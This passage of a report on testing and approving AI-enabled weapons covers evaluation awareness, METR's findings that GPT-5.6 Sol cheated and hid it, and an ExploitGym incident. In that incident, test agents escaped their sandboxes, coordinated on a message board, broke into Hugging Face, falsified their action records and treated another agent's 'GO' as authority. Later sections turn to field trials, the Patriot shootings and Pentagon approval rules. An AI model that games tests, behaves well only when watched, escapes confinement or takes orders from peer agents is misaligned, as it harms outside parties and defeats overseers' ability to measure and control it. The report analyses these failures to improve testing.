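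The study has less independent data than its number of responses suggests. Responses to the same scenario resemble one another, so the researchers treated the scenario as their unit of analysis, which leaves 76 units for escalation. They also had no human answers for comparison, and they state that single multiple-choice questions do not approximate real use. When they offered "none of the above" on a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses, often to combine options or attach conditions.

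Because of the role-play objection, neither 95% nor 8% to 23% can be used as a forecast for a fielded system. The objection is weaker against the finding that answers changed between identical prompts, because a commander needs consistent advice in an exercise as well as in a war. Some of that variation came from the set-up, because the researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that leaves some randomness in a model's answers. A military could choose a setting that makes the answers more repeatable, though this would not make them better.

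An AI agent in a headquarters would receive information about a real crisis largely as text, as Payne's models did in his scenarios. This similarity makes exercises more informative, unless the agent can distinguish an exercise from a real crisis.

### When a model recognises the test

Let f be a model's failure rate in real use. Suppose that the model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those, and that in the other tests it behaves as it would in the field. Then:

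Observed failure rate = (1 − r)·f

If r is 0.9 and the model fails in 1% of real cases, testers will see failures in only 0.1% of their trials. They will need many more trials without a failure before they can claim, with 95% confidence, that the model fails in less than 1% of real cases.

| Share of tests the model recognises | What a 1% field rate looks like in tests | Clean trials needed to show a field rate below 1% |
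|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 299 |
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 373 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 29,956 |

Testers can use the last column only if they know r. If r is 1, no number of trials is enough, because the model behaves well in every test no matter how it behaves elsewhere.

The formula also assumes that the model never mistakes real use for a test. If it does so in a share s of real cases, and behaves well in those too, the observed rate is (1 − r)/(1 − s) times the field rate. When r and s are equal, the model suspects a test equally often in both settings and the two rates match. A model that can tell tests from real use distorts the measurement, and testers can reduce this distortion by making tests more like real use, for instance by replaying messages from a real exercise instead of inventing a scenario.

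Researchers usually estimate r by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts and counting how often it mentions a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did this with OpenAI in September 2025 while trying to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In one experimental training run, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so a fall in misbehaviour after training may partly reflect better recognition of tests.

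If r were 20.6%, an observed failure rate of 1% would mean a field rate of about 1.26%, a modest correction. But a model may respond to signs of a test without writing about them, so r could be higher.

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported a similar concern about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment", but gave no rate that testers could put into the formula. The model also cheated and concealed what it had done, and it did so quite openly. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection.

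By this reasoning, a falling failure rate may indicate either better behaviour or better concealment, which makes it harder to decide whether to approve a system. METR thinks that pre-deployment tests alone cannot determine which, and that evaluators need deep access to the developer's internal systems. It also favours OpenAI's practices of monitoring models in everyday use inside the company and not training them to keep suspicious content out of their written reasoning. Such training could remove the evidence of bad behaviour without changing the behaviour.

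### Three time horizons for one model

METR set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR gave the model software tasks of different lengths and recorded which ones the model completed. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

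METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The time horizon therefore depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

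The highest of the three figures is about 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

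Whether to count cheating as failure or success depends on the purpose of the test. An army that wants to know whether an agent can plan a supply route within the rules should count it as failure. Someone who wants to know what the agent could do if it ignored the rules learns more from counting it as success, since breaking into a grading system takes skill. Under either approach, testers record any cheating they miss as honest success.

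### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, the same kind of behaviour harmed another company. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could break into software. In each task, an agent must exploit a stated weakness in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

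Many agents reached the internet through weaknesses in a shared server for software packages, which they also turned into a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, these agents used login credentials they had found exposed on the internet, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to gain control of parts of the company's production infrastructure.

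Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had detected the intrusion itself and attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, and it disclosed its involvement the next day.

The agents seem to have been trying to get a good score. Some ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the right flags without doing the tasks. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag.

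The agents therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort and was "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer rather than stealing answer keys". OpenAI's own summary puts more weight on the search for solutions online, but also describes the agents' interest in the scorer. The attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the flag and would have accepted the flags they already had.

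METR inferred the motive from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and from the messages on the board. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some of the evidence was false, because agents had found a way to make a record show a different command from the one they ran. METR found this in about 7% of the records it evaluated, always on a small scale. A military that investigates an agent's mistake from the agent's own records could face the same problem.

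Some agents read the board, described the activity as unethical in their reasoning and left without joining in. Another hesitated because its task did not cover attacks on an outside company, but it continued after a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. In its reasoning, it treated that message as authorisation, although the sender had no authority to give it. This may be the most relevant detail for a headquarters agent, which would receive many messages from other agents and have to distinguish a commander's order from a suggestion.

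The incident was a behavioural failure for OpenAI and a security failure for Hugging Face. No outsider had altered OpenAI's models or planted instructions, and OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. But the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without authorisation, so the company had to close the holes and replace the credentials, much as it would have after an attack by criminals.

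The agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure, so OpenAI had a security failure too. It had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the agents found previously unknown weaknesses in the package server. This suggests that a threat model for a system that contains a capable agent should list the agent as a possible attacker with insider access.

OpenAI's fixes follow the same division. It is isolating its sandboxes more strictly, and it now requires automatic monitoring of models' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. It is also changing the training to reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. Earlier training may have done the opposite. In one run that contributed to the main model involved, training reinforced attempts to probe the test environment, which became more frequent.

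OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own retrospective claim, and it had improved the monitors with knowledge of the incident. The company had also missed clearer warnings. An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board in late May, and on 27 June staff responding to a security alert advised that there was no need to stop the test.

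Test conditions also made the models look worse than they would be in ordinary use. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standard ChatGPT software and instructions. Test recognition has the opposite effect, making the failure rate in the field look too low. A tester who removes safeguards to measure a model's capabilities should not report the result as its failure rate in service. A rate measured with safeguards on applies only while they work.

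### Which weapons these results concern

None of the systems in these experiments was a weapon, and no commander had authorised any of them to use force. Richard and colleagues, who identified eight testing assumptions that hold less well for agents, distinguish the model from the agent (the model with its memory and tools) and from the deployed system, which includes the people who use it. The nuclear benchmark tested models, while the Hugging Face incident involved agents with unusual instructions, weakened safeguards and tasks that required breaking into software. A headquarters system would have different instructions and tools, and the officers using it might either notice a mistake or approve it.

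The results are still relevant to a weapon or command system built on a language model, because it could contain one of these models or a closely related one. Richard and colleagues treat the evaluation failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 as symptoms of a wider weakness in testing. Developers cannot yet predict a model's behaviour from its internal workings, so they must observe its responses to selected inputs. A buyer can reasonably ask whether an agent cheats on impossible tasks, whether it accepts orders from other agents and how often its answer changes, but would have to measure the rates again on the system it intends to field.

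The boat and the robot hand are more like the munition's search controller, which also learned from a reward in simulation. They show that the fault can occur, but not how likely it is in a particular controller.

These experiments provide almost no evidence about a fixed recogniser, because it cannot distinguish a test from real use. Its score can still be misleading if pictures from the test set are also in the training set, but that is the developer's mistake, and a search for duplicate pictures can reveal it.

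## Field trials, combat losses and accidents

An image recogniser that scores well on stored pictures may do worse when its camera shakes under a wing in sleet, and the circling controller's fault appears only over a whole flight. Militaries therefore test weapons outdoors before fielding them. They learn more when the weapons are used in combat, although that evidence is much harder to interpret.

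### From the simulator to the range

In the United States, the office that buys a weapon runs the developmental tests with the manufacturer. A separate organisation in each military service runs the operational tests, under DOT&E's oversight. The separation matters because an office that has worked on a weapon for years has an interest in seeing it pass.

The munition might go through these stages:

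| Stage | What is real | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The AI's software | The camera, the weather and the aircraft |
| Bench test | The software and the onboard computer | Real motion and real scenes |
| Captive trial | The camera, the weather and the vehicles on the ground | The munition's control of its own flight |
| Live trial without a warhead | The whole flight, from launch to dive | An ordinary crew and an enemy |
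| Operational test | The crew, the maintenance and the planned tactics | An enemy that is trying to win, and civilians going about their lives |

In a captive trial, the munition stays attached to an aircraft while its camera and recogniser run. One flight over a few villages can produce hundreds of encounters with vehicles, and the testers can reuse the munition the next day. These flights provide a lot of data on the recogniser but almost none on the search controller, because the aircraft's pilot chooses the route. They also leave out the last seconds of an attack, when the munition dives steeply and the vehicle quickly fills the picture.

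Each stage should correct the one before it. If the simulator predicts that the recogniser will mislabel 2% of tractors and the rate in captive trials is 6%, the developer has to repair the simulator before relying on its other results. Live trials are often too few for this kind of check. If ten launches produce no wrong attacks, the true rate of wrong attacks could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

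A good test result may also no longer apply because the weapon has changed. The National Academies note that operational tests can reveal environmental effects that lead developers to retrain a model on new data, and the results of earlier captive flights then no longer count. Developmental tests can also show the effects of some attacks they were not designed to detect. If poisoned training data lowers the model's general accuracy, a test on images excluded from training may show the drop, although the testers will not know the cause.

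Mary Cummings, a professor who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, draws lessons for weapons testing from the record of self-driving cars. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026), she concludes that real-world testing is essential for finding latent failure modes, which are faults that appear only under particular conditions. She warns that testing weapons only in simulation could lead to catastrophic oversights, and recommends that governments invest in physical test ranges for AI.

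An army cannot test its weapons in enemy territory beforehand, so a range cannot provide what a car company gets from testing on the streets where its customers will ride. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* points out that even Waymo, which collected millions of miles of driving data, operates only in limited, carefully mapped places.

### The X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter modified so that experimental software can fly it. DARPA used the aircraft in its Air Combat Evolution programme with the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California.

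The programme began in a simulator. In August 2020, an AI agent from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none. The simulator gave the agent the opponent's exact position, which real sensors would not always provide. The agent also favoured head-on gun attacks, which training rules forbid to human pilots because of the risk of collision. The Air Force therefore could not allow the agent's winning method in a real aircraft with a person aboard.

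In December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A against simulated opponents. Ryan Hefron, the DARPA programme manager, said the team had no major problems but found differences from the simulated results. In September 2023, the aircraft flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to attacks, and the two aircraft eventually flew nose to nose, within 2,000 feet of each other, at 1,200 miles per hour.

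When DARPA announced the trials in April 2024, it reported 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A with a switch to disable the AI. DARPA said that they did not have to use it during the dogfights and that the AI kept to the training rules.

The flights established that learned software can control a fighter at close quarters with a crewed aircraft, and that a test team can change such software quickly without an accident. They did not establish a failure rate. Twenty-one clean flights with identical software would put the upper limit at about 13% per flight, and the software was not identical. The changes averaged nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the team was testing a series of related versions. (A count of lines is a crude measure, since one changed line can matter more than a thousand others.)

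DARPA did not publish the scores of the dogfights, so outsiders cannot judge how well the AI fought. The weapons were simulated, and the AI faced a known opponent in reserved airspace. It did not have to determine whether an unfamiliar aircraft was hostile, which is the judgement an autonomous munition is most likely to get wrong.

The safety pilots' record is also hard to interpret, because a cautious pilot may take over before a manoeuvre that would have ended harmlessly, while a more patient one may let a near miss go by. Testers can address this by recording every intervention, including those by automatic safety limits, and simulating what would have happened without it. An autonomous munition has nobody aboard to intervene, so its estimated failure rate should include test flights that would have failed without the safety pilot.

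If something had gone wrong, the engineers would have been well placed to find the cause. The public account mentions no attack. To tell an attack from an error, investigators would need to know which software version was running and whether anyone had altered it. They would also need the sensor data the AI received, the commands it issued and the commands the aircraft carried out. If the AI ordered a gentle turn and the aircraft turned sharply, the fault arose after the AI issued the command. False sensor data would point to a broken sensor or to someone interfering with it.

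### The 2025 drone-boat trials

The US Navy's trials of small uncrewed boats in 2025 went less smoothly. The boats were part of Replicator, a billion-dollar Pentagon programme to acquire thousands of drones. BlackSea Technologies built the 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), and its rival Saronic built the Corsair. Anduril, L3Harris and other companies supplied the software that steered some of the boats.

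In May, the Navy tried to launch 30 boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the same article, puts the number of idled boats at over a dozen. Crews worked through the night and towed the last boats in at about nine the next morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected immediately.

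The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril attributed the towing to a software fault that it fixed before testing resumed. The company argued that large exercises, which bring together systems built on different assumptions, are the right place to find such problems.

Reuters' *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025) describes two more accidents. In one, a support boat was towing a GARC when the drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. A crew rescued the captain from the water. An account excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* appears to concern the same test. In that account, the towed boats had their engines in neutral and autonomy switched off, and nobody was supposed to enable the software until the boats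 were far out at sea.

The other accident happened in July, during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit its starboard side, flew over the deck and landed in the water beyond. One boat came from Saronic and the other from BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) reports that the video shows the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before the impact.

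A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error. The source said the software failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software from outside companies. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. After the accidents, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. The pause does not prove that L3Harris's software caused either accident, and the company said it stood behind the safety and integrity of its product.

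None of these accounts lists a learned model as a cause. According to the public record, the failures arose in integrating one company's software with another company's boat. This is another instance of the composability problem, since the parts may each have passed their own tests and still have failed when the Navy combined them.

The accounts also do not mention an attack, and one is unlikely, since the test took place off California and the supplier itself attributes the incident to a fault. But the published facts alone do not rule one out. A drone boat may reject a command because the command has the wrong format, because someone is sending forged commands, or because an intruder has changed the boat's settings. An observer on the support boat would see the same idle drone in all three cases.

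To tell them apart, investigators would need a record of every command each boat received, including the sender and the reason for any rejection. They would also need the software and settings on each boat and a recording of the radio traffic. For the towed boat, the decisive record would show who or what switched the autonomy on, and when. For the collision, it would show whether the moving boat received the stalled boat's position and what it did with that information.

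Idling after a bad input may be sensible, because a boat that stops is usually safer than one that follows a corrupted order. But in wartime, an enemy that discovered which inputs make the boats idle could stop a whole group of them without attacking them. The May failure would therefore be worth having a red team study, even though nobody caused it on purpose.

The Navy continued to use both types. In July 2026, US forces used three Corsairs to strike a naval base at Bandar Abbas in Iran, their first use of sea drones in combat, and a GARC took part in live fire for the first time during the sinking of a retired warship off Hawaii. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that operators can drive a GARC manually or give it a target to follow by radar. These missions show that the boats can work, but we can't tell how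 often the 2025 faults still occur without knowing the number of attempts. In June 2026, the Government Accountability Office released an unclassified version of its 2025 review of the Navy's robotic and autonomous systems. The review concluded that the Navy must improve how it develops autonomous systems (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*).

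### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system that detects objects by radar, classifies them and can fire missiles at them with little human involvement. At the time, it classified objects using rules written by engineers rather than a learned model. But operators of AI weapons may face the same problem as the Patriot crews, who had very little time to question the system's classification.

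The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in March. The UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. As the Tornado descended, its flight path met the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. These criteria were very broad because the engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles around the world. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the threat from Iraq.

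The Patriot system showed the Tornado to its crew as a missile coming straight at them. They queried it through the system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves and received no answer. The inquiry thought that the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning its crew. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the Patriot system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

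The crew followed their procedures. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and covered little about false alarms or Iraq's actual weapons. Their own communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had incomplete information about nearby air traffic. With better communications, they might have learned that the "missile" was an aircraft returning to base.

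On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation found that the Patriot crews mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) gives a fuller account, in which interference between Patriot radars may have created a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without realising the system would then fire automatically.

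The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. The board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. Patriot's designers had built it for heavy missile attacks, in which a slow response could be fatal, so its operation was largely automatic and its operators learned to trust it. In Iraq, however, it spent nearly all its time monitoring friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator involvement, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

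These numbers help explain why testing had not prevented the shootings. Two aircraft in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. At that rate, a test with 1,000 friendly flights would have had a 95% chance of ending without a shooting. Demonstrating a lower rate would have taken about 61,000 flights without a shooting. The true rate per encounter was higher, because many sorties never came near a Patriot, but the calculation shows how an error too rare to appear in testing can still kill people in a war with many sorties.

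Tests and exercises had exposed part of the problem, however. The board found that the electronic identification system performed very poorly, that many training exercises had already shown this, and that nobody had permanently fixed it. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, wrote in *Patriot Wars* that earlier operational tests had also revealed classification errors. More trials would have added little for these faults, because somebody still needed the authority and money to act on the results.

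Of the cases here, the Tornado case has the best public evidence for telling an attack from an unprovoked error. The inquiry could compare the aircraft's known route with the classification rules and interview the surviving Patriot crew. Its findings do not depend on any Iraqi interference. The F/A-18 case is harder to judge because a false track caused by friendly radars can look much like one an enemy creates by transmitting false echoes. Investigators would need the raw radar signals from each battery, as well as the tracks on the screen, to trace the false track's source.

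### Drones that finish the attack without their operator

Most small attack drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link, which lets the operator watch the drone's video and steer it into the target. The link is weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings and comes close to enemy jammers, which drown the signal in noise.

Some newer drones can complete this last stretch alone. The operator marks a vehicle in the video, and software finds the marked shape in each frame and steers the drone to keep it in the centre. The drone continues even if the link fails. Companies led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, have supplied Ukraine with one such drone, the Bumblebee. Transformer reports that once a person has selected the target, the Bumblebee can carry out the rest of the attack, including the final strike, though drones of this kind are less accurate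 than skilled human pilots.

Under Directive 3000.09, such a drone is semi-autonomous because an operator chose the target. The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weakens if the software loses the marked vehicle behind smoke and starts tracking a similar one nearby, because the drone then attacks a vehicle that nobody selected. With the link down, nobody can stop the attack.

Jamming does not alter the model, its training data or the scene in front of the camera. It only takes away the person who was correcting the AI. Let j be the share of attacks in which the link fails before impact. Let w1 be the share of attacks that hit the wrong target with an operator watching, and w2 the share when the AI finishes alone. Then:

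Wrong-target rate = (1 − j)·w1 + j·w2

Suppose the error rate is 1% when the drone's link to its operator holds (w1) and 6% when the link fails (w2). If the link fails in 10% of attacks on a test range, the overall error rate is 1.5%. If jamming breaks it in 80% of attacks at the front, the rate is 5%. An enemy with a radio transmitter can therefore more than triple the error rate without knowing anything about the AI. To measure w2, testers have to cut the link deliberately at different points in the flight, because a drone that loses its link 50 metres from the target has less time to make an error than one that loses it a kilometre away.

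The best independent figures concern success rates. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, draws on work with Ukrainian forces. It reports that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian first-person-view drones, which an operator steers by video, failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the operators' skill. Most of those that struck armoured vehicles did not destroy them.

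Bondar (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives a success rate of 70% to 80% for drones with autonomous guidance, compared with 10% to 20% for drones under manual control. Bondar is independent of the manufacturers but relies on Ukrainian sources, and the report does not describe a controlled trial. The two kinds of drone may have had different operators, targets and levels of jamming. The manual rate is also lower than RUSI's figures imply, perhaps because "success" and "reaching the target" are different measures.

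Anduril, a manufacturer, gives a similar figure, saying that electronic warfare left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10% to 15% early in the war, according to Chomsky. The company was explaining why its Altius and Ghost drones had struggled, so it had a reason to stress how hard conditions were for everyone. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said the first Ghost model struggled to withstand Russian electronic warfare, frustrating Ukrainian soldiers. A person with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans.

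These figures are evidence that autonomous guidance helps a drone hit something after jamming, but they don't show how often it hits the wrong target. A drone that misses a tank and lands in a field counts as a failure, and so does one that hits a civilian van. The van strike may count as a success if the van looks like a military vehicle in a blurred final image.

When a drone strikes the wrong vehicle, the public record rarely shows whether the cause was an attack on the drone or an unprovoked error. Jamming is so common near the front that many successful drones meet it too, so its presence at the time of a loss is weak evidence that it caused the loss. To determine the cause, investigators would need to know when the link failed and to have the picture in which the operator marked the target and the pictures that followed. If the drone was drifting towards the wrong vehicle before the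 link failed, jamming did not cause the error, though it may have prevented the operator from correcting it.

### Attributing a loss

Suppose the munition leaves its launcher and nobody hears from it again. It may have hit the right target, run out of fuel, broken a propeller or followed a false satellite position into a hill. These records would help investigators find out:

| Record | What it helps to settle |
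|---|---|
| A check of the model file just before launch | Whether the munition carried the approved model |
| Camera pictures with their labels and scores | Whether the recogniser erred, and on what |
| Radio and satellite-navigation signals | Whether someone was jamming the munition or feeding it a false position |
| Commands received, and the time the link failed | Whether a person or the AI was in control |
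| Steering commands and motor data | Whether the AI chose the wrong path or a part failed |

Some doubt would remain even with all of these records. If the recogniser labelled a launcher with odd stripes as a tractor, the pictures cannot show whether the enemy painted the stripes to deceive an AI or to hide the launcher from people.

Recovering the records is harder. The warhead destroys any that are stored on board. Data can be sent by radio only while the link holds, so transmission tends to fail on the flights where the AI is operating on its own. A munition that crashes intact keeps its records, but the enemy may recover it first. If it erases its memory to protect the model, it may erase the records too.

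Leaving out flights that lose their video link can make a weapon look safer than it is. Suppose an army launches 100 munitions. Thirty send video until impact, and one of these hits the wrong vehicle. The other 70 lose their link. Of these, 40 crash or miss and 30 hit something, six of them the wrong vehicle. The army's video shows one error in 30 strikes, or about 3%, but the true figure is seven in 60, or about 12%. Collecting more video from munitions that keep their link would make the 3% estimate more precise but would not correct it.

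Armies and manufacturers choose what to release from the records they have. Ukraine's armed forces told Reuters that state secrecy laws restrict information about the effectiveness of weapons. This is reasonable in wartime, since Russia could use a list of failures to learn which jammers work, but it leaves outsiders with partial and conflicting accounts. Britain's defence ministry said that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with its Altius drones. Soldiers of Ukraine's SBU security service found that the drones crashed and missed their targets, and reportedly stopped using them in 2024, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. Both accounts may be accurate, because the versions, missions and amount of jamming may have differed.

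In November 2025, an Anduril Altius drone fell 8,000 feet to the ground during a US Air Force test in Florida, and a second spiralled down soon afterwards. An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that the incidents the news agency had documented were isolated examples across hundreds of tests, and the company's blog described the reported failures as a "tiny fraction" of thousands. Reuters could not determine how many Altius flights had failed, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate from either statement.

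Anduril complained that journalists had picked out a few setbacks and omitted the context. It has a point, because reporters hear about crashes more often than about uneventful flights, and a crash count is hard to interpret without the number of flights. But Anduril also presents its own results selectively. According to Chomsky, the company says that an Army brigade with its Ghost X drone performed "300 percent more effectively" against an opposing force than units without it. Readers can't tell how much of that difference came from the drone without knowing how effectiveness was measured and whether the units were otherwise alike. Anduril has not published the flight records that would settle the argument over failure rates.

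## Approval rules, audits and official disputes

Test results and flight records can stop a faulty weapon only if someone is required to read them and has the authority to reject the weapon. In the US military, Directive 3000.09 assigns that duty and authority. Since 2025, the Pentagon has cut or sped up some related checks. It has also tried to exclude a supplier that considers today's AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and the supplier has sued.

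### Testing duties under the directive

The testing rules in Section 3 of the directive apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, whichever purchasing route the programme takes and whether or not DOT&E oversees it. The Department of Defense includes repeated cyber tests in verification and validation to show that the weapon can survive in "contested cyberspace". For weapons with AI, testers must also confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". This wording gives the people who write the requirements a lot of influence. If the requirements don't mention snow, a recogniser that fails in snow could satisfy this rule, although it would still fall short of the directive's general demand for realistic tests.

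Testers must also confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's autonomy software on new data. This would help the weapon's owner respond to a new paint pattern, but it also makes the update channel more valuable to an intruder, who could change the recogniser just as quickly.

After the first operational test, the owner has to test further changes to check that they have not degraded critical safety features. DOT&E can require extra tests for each new "operating state", such as searching or diving. If the permitted moves between states change, it may require a new operational test of the whole weapon. These triggers suit conventional software better than a learned model, because retraining the recogniser might change which vehicles the munition attacks without changing any state or permitted move.

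The directive relies on two older documents for the design. Military Standard 882E, from 2012, sets out a system safety procedure in which engineers list the hazards, grade each by severity and probability, and read the level of risk from a table. A hazard that could kill someone is "catastrophic". In the standard's example figures, a "probable" hazard has a 1% to 10% chance of occurring during an item's life.

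The munition's working life is one flight, and a 0.1% error rate over 50 vehicles gives about a 5% chance of a wrong attack. The hazard is therefore rated catastrophic and probable, the highest level of risk. To drop one level, the chance would have to fall below 0.1% per flight, or about one wrong attack in 50,000 vehicles. The weapon can still be approved at the highest level, but a more senior official has to accept the risk.

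The standard also requires more checks on software that controls a dangerous function without human intervention, including analysis of its design and code. Reading a recogniser's code reveals little about how it will behave, because that depends mostly on the numbers that training produced.

Instruction 8500.01, from 2014, covers cybersecurity, including for computers built into weapons. It is the natural basis for checking whether an intruder could replace or steal the munition's model file. Neither 8500.01 nor 882E fits the painted launcher well, because nobody has altered the munition's computer and 882E focuses on accidents. The clearest basis for testing against paint is the directive's requirement that weapons work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

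The directive gives the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) a role in both assessments. The CDAO monitors AI capabilities and cybersecurity in autonomous weapons and issues guidance on testing their AI. The research and engineering chief sets standards for developmental tests, and DOT&E judges whether the operational tests were realistic.

### Two senior reviews

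Three senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The policy chief and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research and engineering chief joins them for the first, and the acquisition chief for the second.

| Subject | What reviewers verify before development | What reviewers verify before fielding |
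|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The design includes anti-tamper measures and cybersecurity | The programme has put these protections in place |
| Wrong targets | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Tests have assessed reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action |
| Later changes | Plans exist for testing the weapon | Monitoring is in place, and tests have shown that developers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
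| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Displays, training and tactics have been shown to support it |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first review mostly covers designs and plans, so a programme can pass it before anyone has a trained recogniser to test. Reviewers can't compare a failure rate with the weapon's intended use until the second review. By then the military may have spent years and a lot of money on the weapon, which makes it harder to refuse approval.

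Four groups of weapons do not need these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only objects as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jamming

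The hypothetical munition belongs to none of these groups and would need both reviews. A drone that follows a vehicle its operator has marked would need neither, even if it flies the last kilometre without a radio link. An air defence system such as Patriot would probably also be exempt, because it needs to react quickly and an operator can intervene. However, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had only about a minute to intervene. Exempt weapons still have to meet the testing requirements of Section 3.

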